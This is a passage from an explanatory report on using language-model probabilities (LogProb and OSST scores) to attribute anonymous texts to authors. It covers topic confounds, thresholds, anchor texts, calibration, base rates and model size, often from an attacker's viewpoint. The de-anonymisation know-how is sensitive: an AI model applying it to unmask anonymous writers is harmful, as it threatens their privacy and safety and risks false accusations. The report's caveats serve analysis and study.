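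Accuracy is almost the same for bloggers as for film reviewers, although the bloggers in the corpus have far fewer texts, with 35 posts each on average. This suggests that accuracy doesn't depend heavily on how much of an author's writing the model saw in training. However, bloggers choose their own subjects, which may make them easier to tell apart. A better test would repeat the ten-candidate trials with private texts, or with texts written after the model's training by people who had published little before.

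### Texts from the same site

In every trial, Hu and colleagues compared known and disputed texts of the same kind from the same website. A real investigator may have to compare a leaked memo with someone's holiday reviews. Formatting habits, greetings and typical paragraph length can differ between the two even when the same person wrote both.

Two posts from one blog can also share a subject. Among ten bloggers drawn at random, only one may write about knitting, so subject alone could identify the author. Seroussi and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to work in the full Blog corpus, and they are right, because with 19,320 candidates every topic will interest several of them.

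## Does the score measure style or topic?

Suppose a disputed text describes a weekend's sailing, and one candidate, Ben, has a known text about a regatta. With that text in its context, the model gives higher probabilities to words like "harbour" and "spinnaker", so Ben's score goes up whether or not he wrote the disputed text. If "spinnaker" has a probability of one in 100,000 in ordinary prose and one in 1,000 after the regatta text, that word alone adds 4.6 nats to his score, compared with a total lead of 6.1 nats in the Vergès case. If Ann is the real author but her only known text is about a kitchen extension, she may well score lower than Ben.

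Topic has badly misled older methods. *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment by Bischoff and colleagues on fan fiction, amateur stories set in existing fictional worlds. The accuracy of a classifier using three-letter sequences fell from 100% to 44.6% when each author's test stories came from a world that the training data had not paired with that author.

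Altakrori and Cheung (2021), in *The Topic Confusion Task*, proposed a test that separates errors caused by topic from failures to capture style. It switches the pairing of authors and topics between training and testing. For example, Ann's training texts might be about sailing and Ben's about cookery, while in the test Ann writes about cookery and Ben about sailing. If a classifier gives Ann's cookery text to Ben, topic has probably misled it. If it picks Carol, who has written about neither subject, it has more likely failed to recognise Ann's style. The pretrained models BERT and RoBERTa did poorly on this test, worse than simple features such as short word sequences. Those models are older and work differently from the ones in this method, so the result is a reason for caution about LogProb but doesn't measure its weakness.

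### When topic is real evidence

An attacker who wants to identify an author doesn't care whether the evidence comes from style or topic. Topic is legitimate evidence if the true author is more likely than the other candidates to choose it. Suppose Ben writes about sailing in one blog post in five, and each of his colleagues does so in one in 200. On topic alone, an anonymous post about sailing then favours Ben over any one of them by 40 to 1.

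Topic is misleading when something other than the author's preferences determines it. On a sailing club's forum, everyone writes about sailing. If Ben's known post is about a regatta and Ann's is about membership fees, that difference may only reflect which posts the attacker collected. Authors can also deliberately avoid their usual subjects or choose topics that throw suspicion on someone else.

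Desai and colleagues tested how well a recent model could identify authors from topic alone, using 34 new papers on language processing. Given five keywords about a paper's topic and asked for two researchers who work on the problem, Claude Opus 5.5 named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. Given the title and abstract instead, it did so 53% of the time. Given the main text and asked who wrote it, it did so 76% of the time. These numbers don't cleanly separate topic from style, because the questions differed and an abstract contains its authors' phrasing as well as their subject. But specific content clearly reveals much more about who wrote a paper than its general field does.

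A model can also use content and style together. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named a reviewer for the journal *Nature Sustainability*. It explained that a point about economic growth and wellbeing over the long run narrowed the field to a few specialists, and that British spelling with slightly non-native syntax ruled out most of them.

In some settings, topic is nearly enough to identify a writer. *The Assistant Erased You* (Malik and Awan, 2026) trained an attribution system on people's original writing, then tested it on texts that a language model had rewritten for clarity and professionalism. Accuracy fell from 81.5% to 15% among 50 bloggers, but only from 71% to 70% among 25 Reuters journalists who each covered a fixed subject. The rewriting changed the journalists' wording but not their subjects. An attacker could no longer rely on topic to identify these journalists if two of them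 swapped subjects.

### How the OSST score takes topic out

Miralles-González and colleagues designed the one-shot style transfer (OSST) score to give the model the content of the disputed text in advance, so that a known text can only help with the wording. They first prompt Gemma 3, an instruction-tuned model with 12 billion parameters, to paraphrase the known text and the disputed text in "the driest, simplest, and most neutral style possible" while preserving as much of the meaning as it can.

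A frozen base model then receives four pieces of text, and the investigator scores only the last one. Here is an invented example.

| Piece of the input | Label | Text | Scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known text, paraphrased | Neutral text | We left without a map or a plan. We were wet by noon. | No |
| Known text, original | Styled text | Off we went, no map, no plan, soaked by noon. | No |
| Disputed text, paraphrased | Neutral text | She brought out the cake. There were no candles or plates. We finished it by six. | No |
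| Disputed text, original | Styled text | Out came the cake, no candles, no plates, gone by six. | Yes |

The known text and its paraphrase give the model one example of turning neutral prose into this candidate's prose. The paraphrase of the disputed text already mentions the cake, the candles and the plates, so those words are fairly predictable for every candidate. This candidate's example also makes the clipped list and the inverted opening more predictable. An example from a candidate who writes long, tidy sentences would make them less predictable, so the disputed original would get a lower score.

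If *u* is the disputed text, *k* is a known text and N(·) is the neutral paraphrase, the score is

OSST(*u* | *k*) = log P(*u* | N(*k*), *k*, N(*u*))

If a candidate has several known texts, Miralles-González and colleagues calculate a score with each one separately and take the mean. They attribute the anonymous text to the candidate with the highest mean.

The rules of probability show what this leaves out. The paraphraser works from the disputed text alone and never sees the candidate's writing when it produces N(*u*). Writing *n* for N(*u*), it follows that

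log [P(*u* | *k*) / P(*u*)] = log [P(*n* | *k*) / P(*n*)] + log [P(*u* | *n*, *k*) / P(*u* | *n*)]

The left side is the conditional gain that the LogProb method uses. The right side splits that gain into how much the known text helps predict the neutral paraphrase, which mostly reflects content, and how much it helps predict the original wording once the paraphrase is known. OSST ranks candidates by the second part. In theory, the known text's own paraphrase adds no information, because it comes from the known text, but in practice it shows the model what kind of conversion to make. The equation holds exactly for correct probabilities but only approximately for a language model's.

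Suppose Ann wrote the known text in the table, and Ben's known text is about a birthday party. Ben's text might add 8 nats for the disputed text's content and 1 for its wording, while Ann's adds 0 for content and 5 for wording. LogProb would pick Ben, by 9 nats to 5, and OSST would pick Ann, by 5 to 1. But if Ben is the only candidate who ever writes about parties, OSST ignores 8 nats of good evidence. An attacker could calculate both scores and look more closely at cases where they disagree.

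### Results on fiction and emails

Miralles-González and colleagues tested closed-set attribution on collections from PAN, a series of text forensics competitions. The table shows their English results with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The last column is the approximate accuracy of random guessing, calculated from the number of candidates in each problem.

| Collection | Texts | Candidates | Known texts per candidate | Accuracy | Guessing |
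|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN12 | Fiction | 3, 8 or 14 | 2 | 71% | 15% |
| PAN18 | Fan fiction | 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 7 | 70% | 8% |
| PAN19 | Fan fiction | 9 | 7 | 89% | 11% |
| PAN11 | Corporate emails | 26 or 72 | 1 to 50 | 21% | 2% |

PAN18 controls for topic most explicitly. All its disputed stories are fan fiction about one fictional world, or fandom, while the candidates' known stories belong to other fandoms. Names of characters and places, such as Hogwarts, therefore can't link a disputed story to its author. PAN19 also has authors crossing between fandoms, and its accuracy is probably higher partly because it has only nine candidates. Miralles-González and colleagues describe no such control for PAN12 or PAN11. PAN12 has at most 71 disputed texts, so its result has a standard error of at least five percentage points.

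Texts from different fandoms can still have similar subjects. Someone who writes sad romances about wizards may also write them about starship captains. Wang reports that in PAN's later fan-fiction tasks, two texts by the same author were still more alike in topic than two by different authors. On one of these collections, a model that used only content words scored 0.95 at distinguishing same-author pairs from different-author pairs (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). OSST's 70% and 89% are still good evidence that it works without the obvious topical clues, because the neutral paraphrase should account for much of the remaining similarity.

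The result on the short, noisy emails is poor, although it is about ten times what guessing would achieve. Emails can still be attributed, since Malik and Awan's system identified the sender of 71% of messages among 20 employees of Enron, the American energy company. Some of that accuracy came from signatures, and it fell to 58% when Malik and Awan removed sign-off names and quoted text. OSST would gain little from a signature, because if the paraphrase kept the name, the model could predict it whichever candidate's text it was given.

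Accuracy was lower in languages other than English. Averaged over PAN18 and PAN19, the same Llama model scored 80% in English, 74% in Spanish, 62% in Italian and 55% in French. Polish appears only in PAN18, where the model scored 52% in Polish and 70% in English. Miralles-González and colleagues deliberately chose models trained mainly on English, which probably explains some of the gap. Even so, OSST with this model beat all the trained systems they compared it with in all four languages, and it needed no labelled writing in any of them.

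### What happens without the paraphrase

The most direct evidence about topic comes from an experiment in which Miralles-González and colleagues left out the neutral versions. They gave the model one text from a verification pair and had it predict the other as a continuation, much as in the LogProb method. Some of the collections of pairs let topic vary freely, so a change of subject often coincides with a change of author. Others take their pairs from discussions of a single topic.

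Without the paraphrase, performance stayed about the same or improved where topic and author coincided, but fell sharply where the collection controlled for topic. Miralles-González and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of continuing a text after a change of subject, especially in the first few words. If a post about mortgages follows one about football, the model assigns its opening a very low probability, so the pair is easy to classify as the work of two people. This doesn't help distinguish two people who are both writing about mortgages.

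So a score without the paraphrase depends heavily on topic when topic is available as a clue. It is harder to say how much this inflates Hu and colleagues' accuracy. In closed-set attribution, the general difficulty of the disputed text cancels out across candidates, but how closely its subject matches each candidate's known text still affects the ranking. Telling the model to ignore differences in topic hardly changed accuracy, but this is weak evidence that topic didn't matter, because a base model may not follow instructions. A better check would be to rank the same reviewers and bloggers with both LogProb and OSST.

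### Does the paraphrase have to be neutral?

A paraphrase can fail by keeping some of the author's style. If the neutral version keeps "whilst", the model will predict "whilst" in the original no matter which candidate's text it is conditioned on. This loss of evidence narrows the gaps between candidates' scores, but it doesn't favour any candidate.

Losing content is a more serious problem because it lets topic back into the score. If the paraphraser turns "spinnaker" into "sail", the model has to predict the original word, and a known text about a regatta will help it do so. The neutral prompt makes this more likely because it instructs the paraphraser to replace as many words as possible with simpler or more common ones.

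Miralles-González and colleagues compared the neutral prompt with one that asked for a natural paraphrase and another that asked for the style of Shakespeare. They used a separate model to score how close in meaning each paraphrase was to its original, with 1 as the highest score. The table shows the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with the average similarity in brackets.

| Collection | Neutral | Plain | Shakespearean |
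|---|---|---|---|
| PAN12 | 70% (0.79) | 59% (0.88) | 71% (0.75) |
| PAN18 | 70% (0.82) | 74% (0.78) | 78% (0.72) |
| PAN19 | 89% (0.79) | 87% (0.75) | 86% (0.66) |

The Shakespearean paraphrase did best on two of the three collections. Its lead on PAN12 was negligible, but on PAN18 it identified 18 more of the 209 disputed texts than the neutral one. With smaller models, the neutral paraphrase came first or tied for first in eight of nine comparisons. Shakespearean English may hide the author's own style more thoroughly, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the plain paraphrase, which presumably hides it less, also beat the neutral one on PAN18. Apparently the paraphrase has to give the content in words other than the author's, but those words don't have to be neutral.

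Shakespearean paraphrases of Reddit posts lost much more meaning than neutral ones, with a similarity of about 0.5 compared with roughly 0.75. On the two Reddit collections with the strictest control of topic, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was lower with the Shakespearean paraphrases (58 versus 63 and 61 versus 63), as one would expect if lost content harms the method. On a Reddit collection with looser control, however, the model scored higher with the Shakespearean paraphrases, by 76 to 69. Among the four attribution collections, the neutral paraphrases lost the most meaning on the emails, where similarity averaged 0.70, which may have contributed to the poor result there.

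Ordinary rewriting certainly preserves some of an author's style, or at least something that identifies the author. In Malik and Awan's experiment, a simpler classifier based on short sequences of letters and words still identified the right blogger 42.5% of the time after rewriting, compared with 2% for guessing. Part of that accuracy must come from the subject matter. Their rewriting model had only 1.5 billion parameters and was not instructed to write neutral prose, so Gemma's paraphrases may well retain less that identifies the author.

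The score might also respond to the habits of one paraphraser. *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2026) tests this for a related system, which learns to represent style by reconstructing texts from their paraphrases, without knowing who wrote them. The system was nearly as good at recognising shared authorship as one trained for that purpose, scoring 0.74 against 0.78 according to Wang, where 0.5 is chance. It should have failed at this task if it had learned only a paraphraser's quirks, so what a paraphrase leaves out seems to contain information about the author. OSST also uses the same paraphraser for every candidate's text, so many of the paraphraser's quirks should affect all the scores alike.

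### Can style and content be separated at all?

OSST treats whatever the paraphrase preserves as content and everything else as style, but a writer's habits don't always divide that way. If a reviewer complains about the running time of every film, the neutral version will include the complaint, so the habit adds almost nothing to the score, even though it may be one of the reviewer's most recognisable. Miralles-González and colleagues consider it an open question whether style and content can be separated.

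Wang's survey contains evidence on both sides. Mikros and Argiri studied two Greek journalists who both wrote about culture and politics. The frequency of four out of ten common grammatical words depended on the topic. One journalist wrote longer sentences than the other on culture but shorter ones on politics. But at least for these two journalists, much of the difference in style did not depend on topic. When Mikros and Argiri kept only 22 measures that seemed topic-neutral, they could no longer identify the topic better than chance, while their accuracy at identifying the author fell only from 96% to 93%.

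Sundararajan and Woodard tested an attribution system with certain words hidden. On newspaper columns where the topic changed between training and test, hiding names of people and places raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, and hiding all common nouns instead barely affected it. On film reviews, hiding the common nouns cut accuracy from 65% to 50%. The nouns evidently helped to identify the reviewers, but a noun reflects both what someone chose to discuss and which word they chose for it, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

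The linguist Jack Grieve goes further and questions whether the remaining differences reflect personal style at all. He compared two columnists on the same newspaper and found that one tended to narrate past events while the other tended to explain and argue. In his view, attribution methods detect slight differences in the registers people adopt, meaning the kinds of language that suit particular situations. If so, the differences might disappear when the same people write something else.

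OSST's neutral paraphrase removes register along with personal style, so the known text has to supply both. A chatty known text will help the model predict any chatty disputed text, whoever wrote it, much as the regatta text helped with sailing. A change of genre can also reduce accuracy more than a change of topic. In a study of 21 students who each wrote in six genres on six topics, accuracy was 94% when the test topic was new and 82% when the test genre was new. Miralles-González and colleagues compared emails with emails and fiction with fiction, so their results don't show how well OSST works when the genre changes.

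## Can it tell when none of the candidates wrote the text?

The procedure described so far can't, because it always names the candidate with the highest score, even if someone else wrote the text. The softmax shares don't reveal the problem, since they depend only on the differences between scores. If the disputed text scored −200, −202 and −205 instead of −100, −102 and −105, the top candidate's share would still be 88%, although all three candidates would fit the text far worse.

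The investigator can allow "none of them" as an answer only by setting a score threshold, chosen on texts of known authorship, and rejecting the top candidate if their score doesn't exceed it. Verification also needs a threshold, because there are no other candidates to compare with. Raw log-probabilities are unsuitable for setting a threshold because the same score can mean different things for different disputed texts.

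### Length distorts both totals and averages

Longer texts get lower total log-probabilities, whoever wrote them. With a threshold of −500 nats, nearly every 40-word comment would pass, at about −120, and nearly every 320-word review would fail, at about −960.

Dividing by the number of tokens removes most, but not all, of this effect. The opening of a text is harder to predict than the rest because the model has seen little of the text itself. Suppose each of the first 50 tokens scores −4 nats and each later one −2.5. A 100-token text totals −325, an average of −3.25 per token, while a 400-token text totals −1,075, an average of −2.69. The gap of 0.56 nats per token is about thirty times the 0.019 nats per word that separated the two candidates in the Vergès case.

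Miralles-González and colleagues describe their OSST score as an average per token, and say that shorter texts score higher because the opening of a text is hard to predict. Shorter texts do have higher totals, but a hard opening should lower their averages. Either way, scores for short and long texts aren't comparable. Subject and genre also affect the score, since a thank-you note full of stock phrases is easier to predict than a poem.

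### Three ways to make scores comparable

Miralles-González and colleagues use three corrections, which an invented example can illustrate. One disputed text is a 400-token complaint by Ann, a candidate, and the other is a 60-token thank-you note by an outsider. The anchor texts are by other people who are not candidates. The table gives average OSST scores in nats per token.

| Known text in the input | Complaint (by Ann) | Thank-you note (by an outsider) |
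|---|---|---|
| Ann's | −2.50 | −2.04 |
| Ben's | −2.62 | −2.02 |
| Carol's | −2.64 | −2.08 |
| Dave's | −2.64 | −2.10 |
| None | −2.70 | −2.24 |
| Anchor text 1 | −2.61 | −2.01 |
| Anchor text 2 | −2.66 | −2.09 |

Ann scores highest for the complaint, at −2.50, and Ben scores highest for the note, at −2.02. Because Ben's score is higher than Ann's, any threshold on the raw scores that accepts Ann also accepts Ben.

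For open-set attribution, Miralles-González and colleagues standardise the scores of all the candidates' known texts on the same disputed text by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. For the complaint, the mean is −2.60 and the standard deviation is 0.058, so Ann is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. For the note, the mean is −2.06 and the standard deviation is 0.032, so Ben is about 1.3 above. A threshold of 1.5 now correctly accepts Ann and rejects Ben. The correction needs no extra runs of the model.

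The weakness of this test is that the result depends on who else is on the list. With only four scores, none can be more than 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, however strong the match. With a long list, somebody will stand out by luck. If the scores follow a bell curve and nobody on the list wrote the text, the best of ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the best of fifty about 2.2. A threshold chosen with ten candidates would therefore produce too many false accusations in a group of fifty. An outsider can also resemble one candidate more than the others. If the disputed text has British spelling and only Carol is British, she will stand out even if a British person who isn't on the list wrote it.

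**Subtracting the score without a known text (nOSST-ZS).** Verification has only one candidate, so the score can't be standardised across candidates. An alternative is to run the model again with the neutral paraphrase of the disputed text but no known text, and subtract this second score from the first. ZS stands for zero-shot, which means the model gets no example to follow. This is the OSST version of the conditional gain. Ann gets −2.50 + 2.70 = 0.20 for the complaint, and Ben gets −2.02 + 2.24 = 0.22 for the note, so the wrong match still scores higher.

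Miralles-González and colleagues found a bias that would produce this kind of error. On Reddit posts, the gain was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones, so short texts had higher average gains. This is probably because any known text, whoever wrote it, gives the model an example of the sort of rewriting to predict. The example helps most at the start, when the model has seen little of the disputed text.

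**Subtracting the best anchor score (nOSST-RS, where RS stands for random sampling).** Miralles-González and colleagues also score the disputed text with each of a fixed set of anchor texts in place of the candidate's text, then subtract the highest of these scores from the candidate's score. This cancels the help that any example would give. Ann gets −2.50 + 2.61 = 0.11 and Ben gets −2.02 + 2.01 = −0.01. The result is positive only if the candidate's text helps more than every anchor text does.

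A threshold of zero isn't very strict. Suppose a candidate did not write the disputed text, and their known text is no more likely to score highest than any of ten anchor texts. It will still beat all ten, and so score above zero, about once in eleven times. If the investigator tests ten such candidates against the same anchors, at least one will score above zero half the time. Miralles-González and colleagues instead choose their threshold from labelled examples. For verification, they also score each pair in both directions, predicting each text from the other, and average the two results.

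### How well the corrections work

Miralles-González and colleagues tested standardised scores on the PAN19 fan fiction, with nine candidates per problem and some stories by people outside the list. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 89% when the author was certain to be on the list. The best trained system in the comparison, with its scores standardised in the same way, reached 61%. The Llama model's F1 score for deciding only whether the author was on the list was 75%, averaged over the "yes" and "no" answers. These results don't show how often the system attributed an outsider's story to a candidate, the error that would do most harm in a real case.

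A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters achieved the strongest verification results. The table shows its average F1 score on eleven collections of text pairs, with ten anchor texts for nOSST-RS. Random guessing would score about 50% at best.

| Text | Collections | nOSST-ZS | nOSST-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction | 2 | 79.2% | 84.0% |
| Reddit | 6 | 69.5% | 74.8% |
| StackExchange | 3 | 66.0% | 68.9% |
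| All | 11 | 70.3% | 74.9% |

The anchor texts improved the result on all eleven collections, though there were a few exceptions with smaller models. Scores are lower where the subjects of the paired texts provide little evidence of authorship. nOSST-RS scored 68% and 69% on the two Reddit collections with the strictest control of topic.

These results required labelled data in addition to a frozen model and two texts. Miralles-González and colleagues chose each threshold using 2,000 labelled pairs from the collection's own training set. An attacker can rank candidates without labelled writing, but needs some way to set a threshold to get a yes-or-no answer.

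One anchor text gave a large improvement over nOSST-ZS, and each further one helped less. The smaller models levelled off before ten anchors, while the Mistral model still seemed to be improving. Each anchor requires another run of the model for every disputed text, so an attacker with many texts to check could reasonably stop at a few.

### Finding suitable anchor texts

The anchor texts also came from the training set of the collection being tested, so Reddit posts had Reddit anchors and fan fiction had fan-fiction anchors. Miralles-González and colleagues say this isn't feasible in real-world applications. An investigator with an anonymous threat, for example, may have few comparable threats to use as anchors.

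Unsuitable anchors could make someone who didn't write a text look like its author. Suppose the investigator in the example had used extracts from academic papers as anchors for the thank-you note, and the best of them had scored only −2.12. Ben would then get −2.02 + 2.12 = 0.10, almost the same as Ann's 0.11 for the text she really wrote. Ben's known text would have scored higher than the anchors because it is informal, which is not evidence that he wrote the note.

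The impostors method, an older technique, has had this trouble. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2024) describes how it compares the disputed text with the candidate's writing and with texts by other people, the "impostors". It repeats the comparison many times, each time leaving out a random selection of features, and accepts the candidate only if their writing is consistently the closest. In tests by Halvani on chat logs, the method was 92% accurate when the impostors were other chat logs, 74% when they were blogs, and 54%, barely better than chance, when they were business emails or academic articles.

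The loss isn't always so severe. Nini and colleagues tested how much accuracy LambdaG loses when its reference texts, the writing by other people that it uses for comparison, come from a different collection, trying every pairing of twelve collections. Using one kind of review as the reference for another reduced accuracy only slightly. Accuracy stayed well above chance even when academic papers were the reference for chat logs, though it fell by 27 percentage points from 95.5%. They suggest that the reference texts mainly discount sequences that nearly everyone uses, like "of the". But LambdaG hides most content words before comparing texts, so OSST may be more sensitive to a poor choice of anchors.

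A large number of anchors might make up for a poor match. Koppel and Winter, who developed the impostors method, found that about 200 impostors from web searches could compensate for not controlling the genre. Nobody seems to have tried this with nOSST-RS. Miralles-González and colleagues suggested using a trained authorship system to find suitable anchors, but did not test this.

### What happens when the threshold moves

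An investigator who has no labelled pairs like the case in hand could use a threshold chosen on other texts. Miralles-González and colleagues tested this with the 8-billion-parameter model by choosing the threshold on one collection and applying it to another. Performance usually fell only modestly, even between fan fiction, StackExchange and Reddit. It fell much more with the PAN20 fan fiction, perhaps partly because its texts are much longer than most of the others. Length can't be the whole explanation, because with nOSST-RS a threshold from one of the StackExchange collections did work on PAN20.

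Two studies of German text show how much trained verification systems can lose when the type of text changes. Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, collected stories, reviews and forum posts from a fan-fiction website. A language model that they trained on pairs of reviews had an F1 score of 0.89 on other reviews. When they trained it on stories or forum posts instead, its score on reviews was about 0.2 lower. Another of their systems measures style in a fixed way, so they adjusted only its threshold to each genre. It was less sensitive to a change of genre, which suggests that much of the language model's loss came from its training and that using a threshold set on another genre may do less harm. In the other study, *GerAV* (2026), moving to a different source of text lowered the tested models' scores by only 0.06 on average.

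The time between two texts also matters. Kiefer and colleagues found that the F1 score on reviews fell from 0.90 for pairs written within a year of each other to 0.69 for pairs written nine to ten years apart. On forum posts it fell from 0.76 to 0.68. If conditioning on a known text has the same weakness, a threshold chosen on pairs written close together will probably reject some true authors whose only known writing is ten years older than the anonymous text.

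### The forensic likelihood ratio

A yes-or-no threshold throws information away, because a score just above it and one far above it lead to the same answer. Forensic scientists prefer to report how strong the evidence is. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is under two hypotheses:

LR = P(evidence | the candidate wrote the text) / P(evidence | someone else wrote the text)

The numerator of the ratio measures how similar the texts are, and the denominator measures how typical their shared features are among other possible writers. Suppose a candidate always writes "whilst", and the disputed text always uses it too. The ratio is 2 if half of the other people who might have written the text share this habit, and 100 if only one in a hundred does. The two texts are equally similar in both cases, but the match is much stronger evidence that the candidate wrote the disputed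 text when the habit is rare.

The nOSST-RS score is related to this, since the anchor texts give some idea of what is typical. But it subtracts only the best anchor, whereas the denominator of the ratio should average over everyone else who might have written the text. In any case, the result isn't a usable likelihood ratio. Ann's lead of 0.11 nats per token over 400 tokens is 44 nats, which taken literally means odds of about 10<sup>19</sup> to 1, far higher than one complaint can justify.

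Turning scores into believable ratios takes calibration. The usual technique, logistic regression, multiplies every score by one constant and adds another. The investigator chooses the two constants using pairs of texts of known authorship. A measure called C<sub>llr</sub> then checks the results on further pairs:

C<sub>llr</sub> = ½ × [average of log<sub>2</sub>(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log<sub>2</sub>(1 + LR) over different-author pairs]

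A system that always reports a ratio of 1, which favours neither answer, has a C<sub>llr</sub> of exactly 1, and lower is better. The measure penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the system reports 10,000 to 1 in favour of the candidate, the penalty for that pair is almost zero when the candidate is the author and 13.3 when they are not. On the twelve collections that Nini and colleagues used, LambdaG's raw scores gave a C<sub>llr</sub> of between 1.6 and 18.0, and calibration lowered this to between 0.25 and 0.89.

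Calibration needs labelled pairs that resemble the case, and these are often hard to find. In July 2026, Barlow and colleagues tested whether a simple formula could replace calibration. One formula divides the score by the square root of the text's length, as described earlier. The other, the Hapax Correction, multiplies the score by the proportion of tokens that occur only once in the disputed text, which reduces the score more for repetitive texts. For example, if a 500-token text has a score of 60 and 50 of its tokens occur only once, the corrected score is 6. LambdaG scores are base-10 logarithms of the odds, so the odds drop from 10<sup>60</sup>:1 to 1,000,000:1. The square-root formula would give about 480:1.

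The Hapax Correction and the square-root formula were each compared with logistic regression on fifteen collections, including emails, tweets, reviews and academic papers. The Hapax Correction did at least as well as logistic regression in 45% of tests, and the square-root formula did in 25%. When the Hapax Correction did worse, it was within 5% of logistic regression more than half the time. It was also more reliable when labelled data was scarce. With only 40 or 60 labelled pairs, logistic regression sometimes gave a C<sub>llr</sub> above 1, although with long texts it could also come close to a perfect score. The Hapax Correction failed on text messages when there were only about 100 tokens of known writing.

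Barlow and colleagues used LambdaG, which counts how often short sequences of tokens occur rather than using a neural language model. It predicts each token from up to nine preceding tokens in the same sentence. It also replaces most content words with their part of speech, so "the cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N". The formulas might still help with OSST or LogProb scores, but someone would have to test them, because a large language model's scores may be inflated by a different amount.

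A court would want such a test. Mikros explains that US federal judges consider a technique's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. He also recommends treating AI involvement as a competing hypothesis. If a language model wrote or reworded the disputed text, "someone else wrote it" has to include language models as well as other people, and anchor texts by human writers won't show what is typical of that wider group.

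### One author among 1,000 suspects

Even with a well-calibrated ratio, the probability that a suspect wrote the text also depends on how many other people could have written it. Suppose a verification system correctly flags 80% of true authors and wrongly flags 20% of other people. On a test with equal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs, its F1 score would be 80%, higher than the 74.9% average for nOSST-RS.

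Now suppose that 1,000 people could have written an anonymous post, and one of them did. The system has an 80% chance of flagging the author. It will also flag about 200 of the other 999. The probability that a flagged suspect is the author is therefore

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 999) = 0.8 / 200.6 ≈ 0.4%

A flag multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so odds of 1 to 999 become 4 to 999, or about a 0.4% chance. If other evidence, such as a log of who opened a file, had already narrowed the suspects to ten, the same flag would mean a 31% chance that the flagged suspect wrote the text.

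A stricter threshold helps, but it misses more authors. If the system recognised only 40% of authors but wrongly flagged just 1% of other people, a flagged suspect among the 1,000 would have a 4% chance of being the author. For even odds, a system that still recognised 80% of authors could wrongly flag only about one other person in 1,250. Measuring an error rate that low would take many thousands of pairs of texts by different people, and those texts would have to resemble the ones in the case.

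Most F1 scores and accuracies in this area come from tests with far more true matches than a real list of suspects would contain, so they don't show how a method would do in such a search. Lermen and colleagues report more useful figures for their system for matching online accounts, which found up to 68% of the true matches while 90% of the matches it named were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none at that precision. But the 90% would fall if the system searched a pool in which a smaller share of the accounts had a true match.

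## Do larger models identify writers more accurately?

Larger models probably identify writers more accurately, although the evidence is stronger for the OSST score than for LogProb. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Hu and colleagues ran their ten-candidate trials on Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows how often each model ranked the true author first, and each figure comes from 100 trials.

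| Model | Parameters | Base, reviews | Base, blogs | Chat version, reviews | Chat version, blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 80% | 79% | 68% | 69% |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 84% | 81% | – | – |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 88% | 88% | 79% | 83% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 82% | 84% | 69% | 68% |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 85% | 82% | 79% | 79% |

Among the base models, Llama 2 improved with size on both collections, while Llama 3 gained three points on reviews and lost two on blogs. The older Llama-2-70B had the highest scores, above those of Llama-3-70B, the model used for the headline figure of 85%.

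### Are the gains larger than chance?

If two models each have an accuracy of about *p* over *n* trials, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 100 trials and an accuracy of 84%, that is 5.2 percentage points, so the difference has to be about ten points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. No two sizes of the same base model differ by that much on either collection.

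From the smallest Llama 2 model to the largest, accuracy rises eight points on reviews and nine on blogs. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce gains that large about one time in eight for reviews and one time in twelve for blogs. When the two collections are combined, accuracy rises from 79.5% to 88% over 200 trials per model, and chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. For Llama 3, combined accuracy is 83% for the smallest model and 83.5% for the largest. Size could still have an effect, because the data fit anything from a loss of seven points to a gain of eight.

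These calculations assume that all the trials are independent, though the review trials reuse the same 62 people. If every model faced the same 100 trials, a trial-by-trial comparison would probably detect smaller differences, but Hu and colleagues published only totals. A four-in-five chance of detecting an improvement from 82% to 86% would require about 1,300 independent trials per model.

Model size made almost no difference to how often the true author ranked in the top five. Across the two collections, this happened in 195 of 200 trials with Llama-2-7B, 194 with Llama-2-70B, and 193 with each of the two Llama 3 models. On this evidence, an investigator who only wants to narrow ten candidates to five has no reason to use the larger model.

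### The OSST score improves more steeply

Miralles-González and colleagues tested smaller base models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the fiction and email collections.

| Model | PAN12 fiction | PAN18 fan fiction | PAN19 fan fiction | PAN11 emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 1 billion | 33% | 46% | 70% | 24% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 44% | 52% | 72% | 23% |
| Gemma, 4 billion | 61% | 63% | 84% | 24% |
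| Llama, 8 billion | 71% | 70% | 89% | 21% |

Within the Llama family, accuracy rose by 27 points on PAN12, 18 on PAN18 and 17 on PAN19. Chance is unlikely to explain any of these gains. Even on PAN12, which has the fewest texts, a gain this large would occur by chance less than once in 200 times, again treating the texts as independent. Accuracy also rose in other languages, by 18 points in French, 20 in Italian, 21 in Spanish and 22 in Polish.

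Verification also improved with size. With ten anchor texts, the average F1 score over eleven collections was 67.4% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 71.9% for the 8-billion Llama model and 74.9% for Mistral's 24-billion model. Without anchors, the scores were 64.0%, 67.8% and 70.3%. The smallest model with anchors did about as well as the 8-billion model without them, so an attacker with modest hardware can partly compensate for using a small model by running it more often. The paraphrasing model's size mattered less. When Miralles-González and colleagues replaced the 12-billion Gemma paraphraser with a 4-billion one, performance on the Reddit and StackExchange collections fell only slightly.

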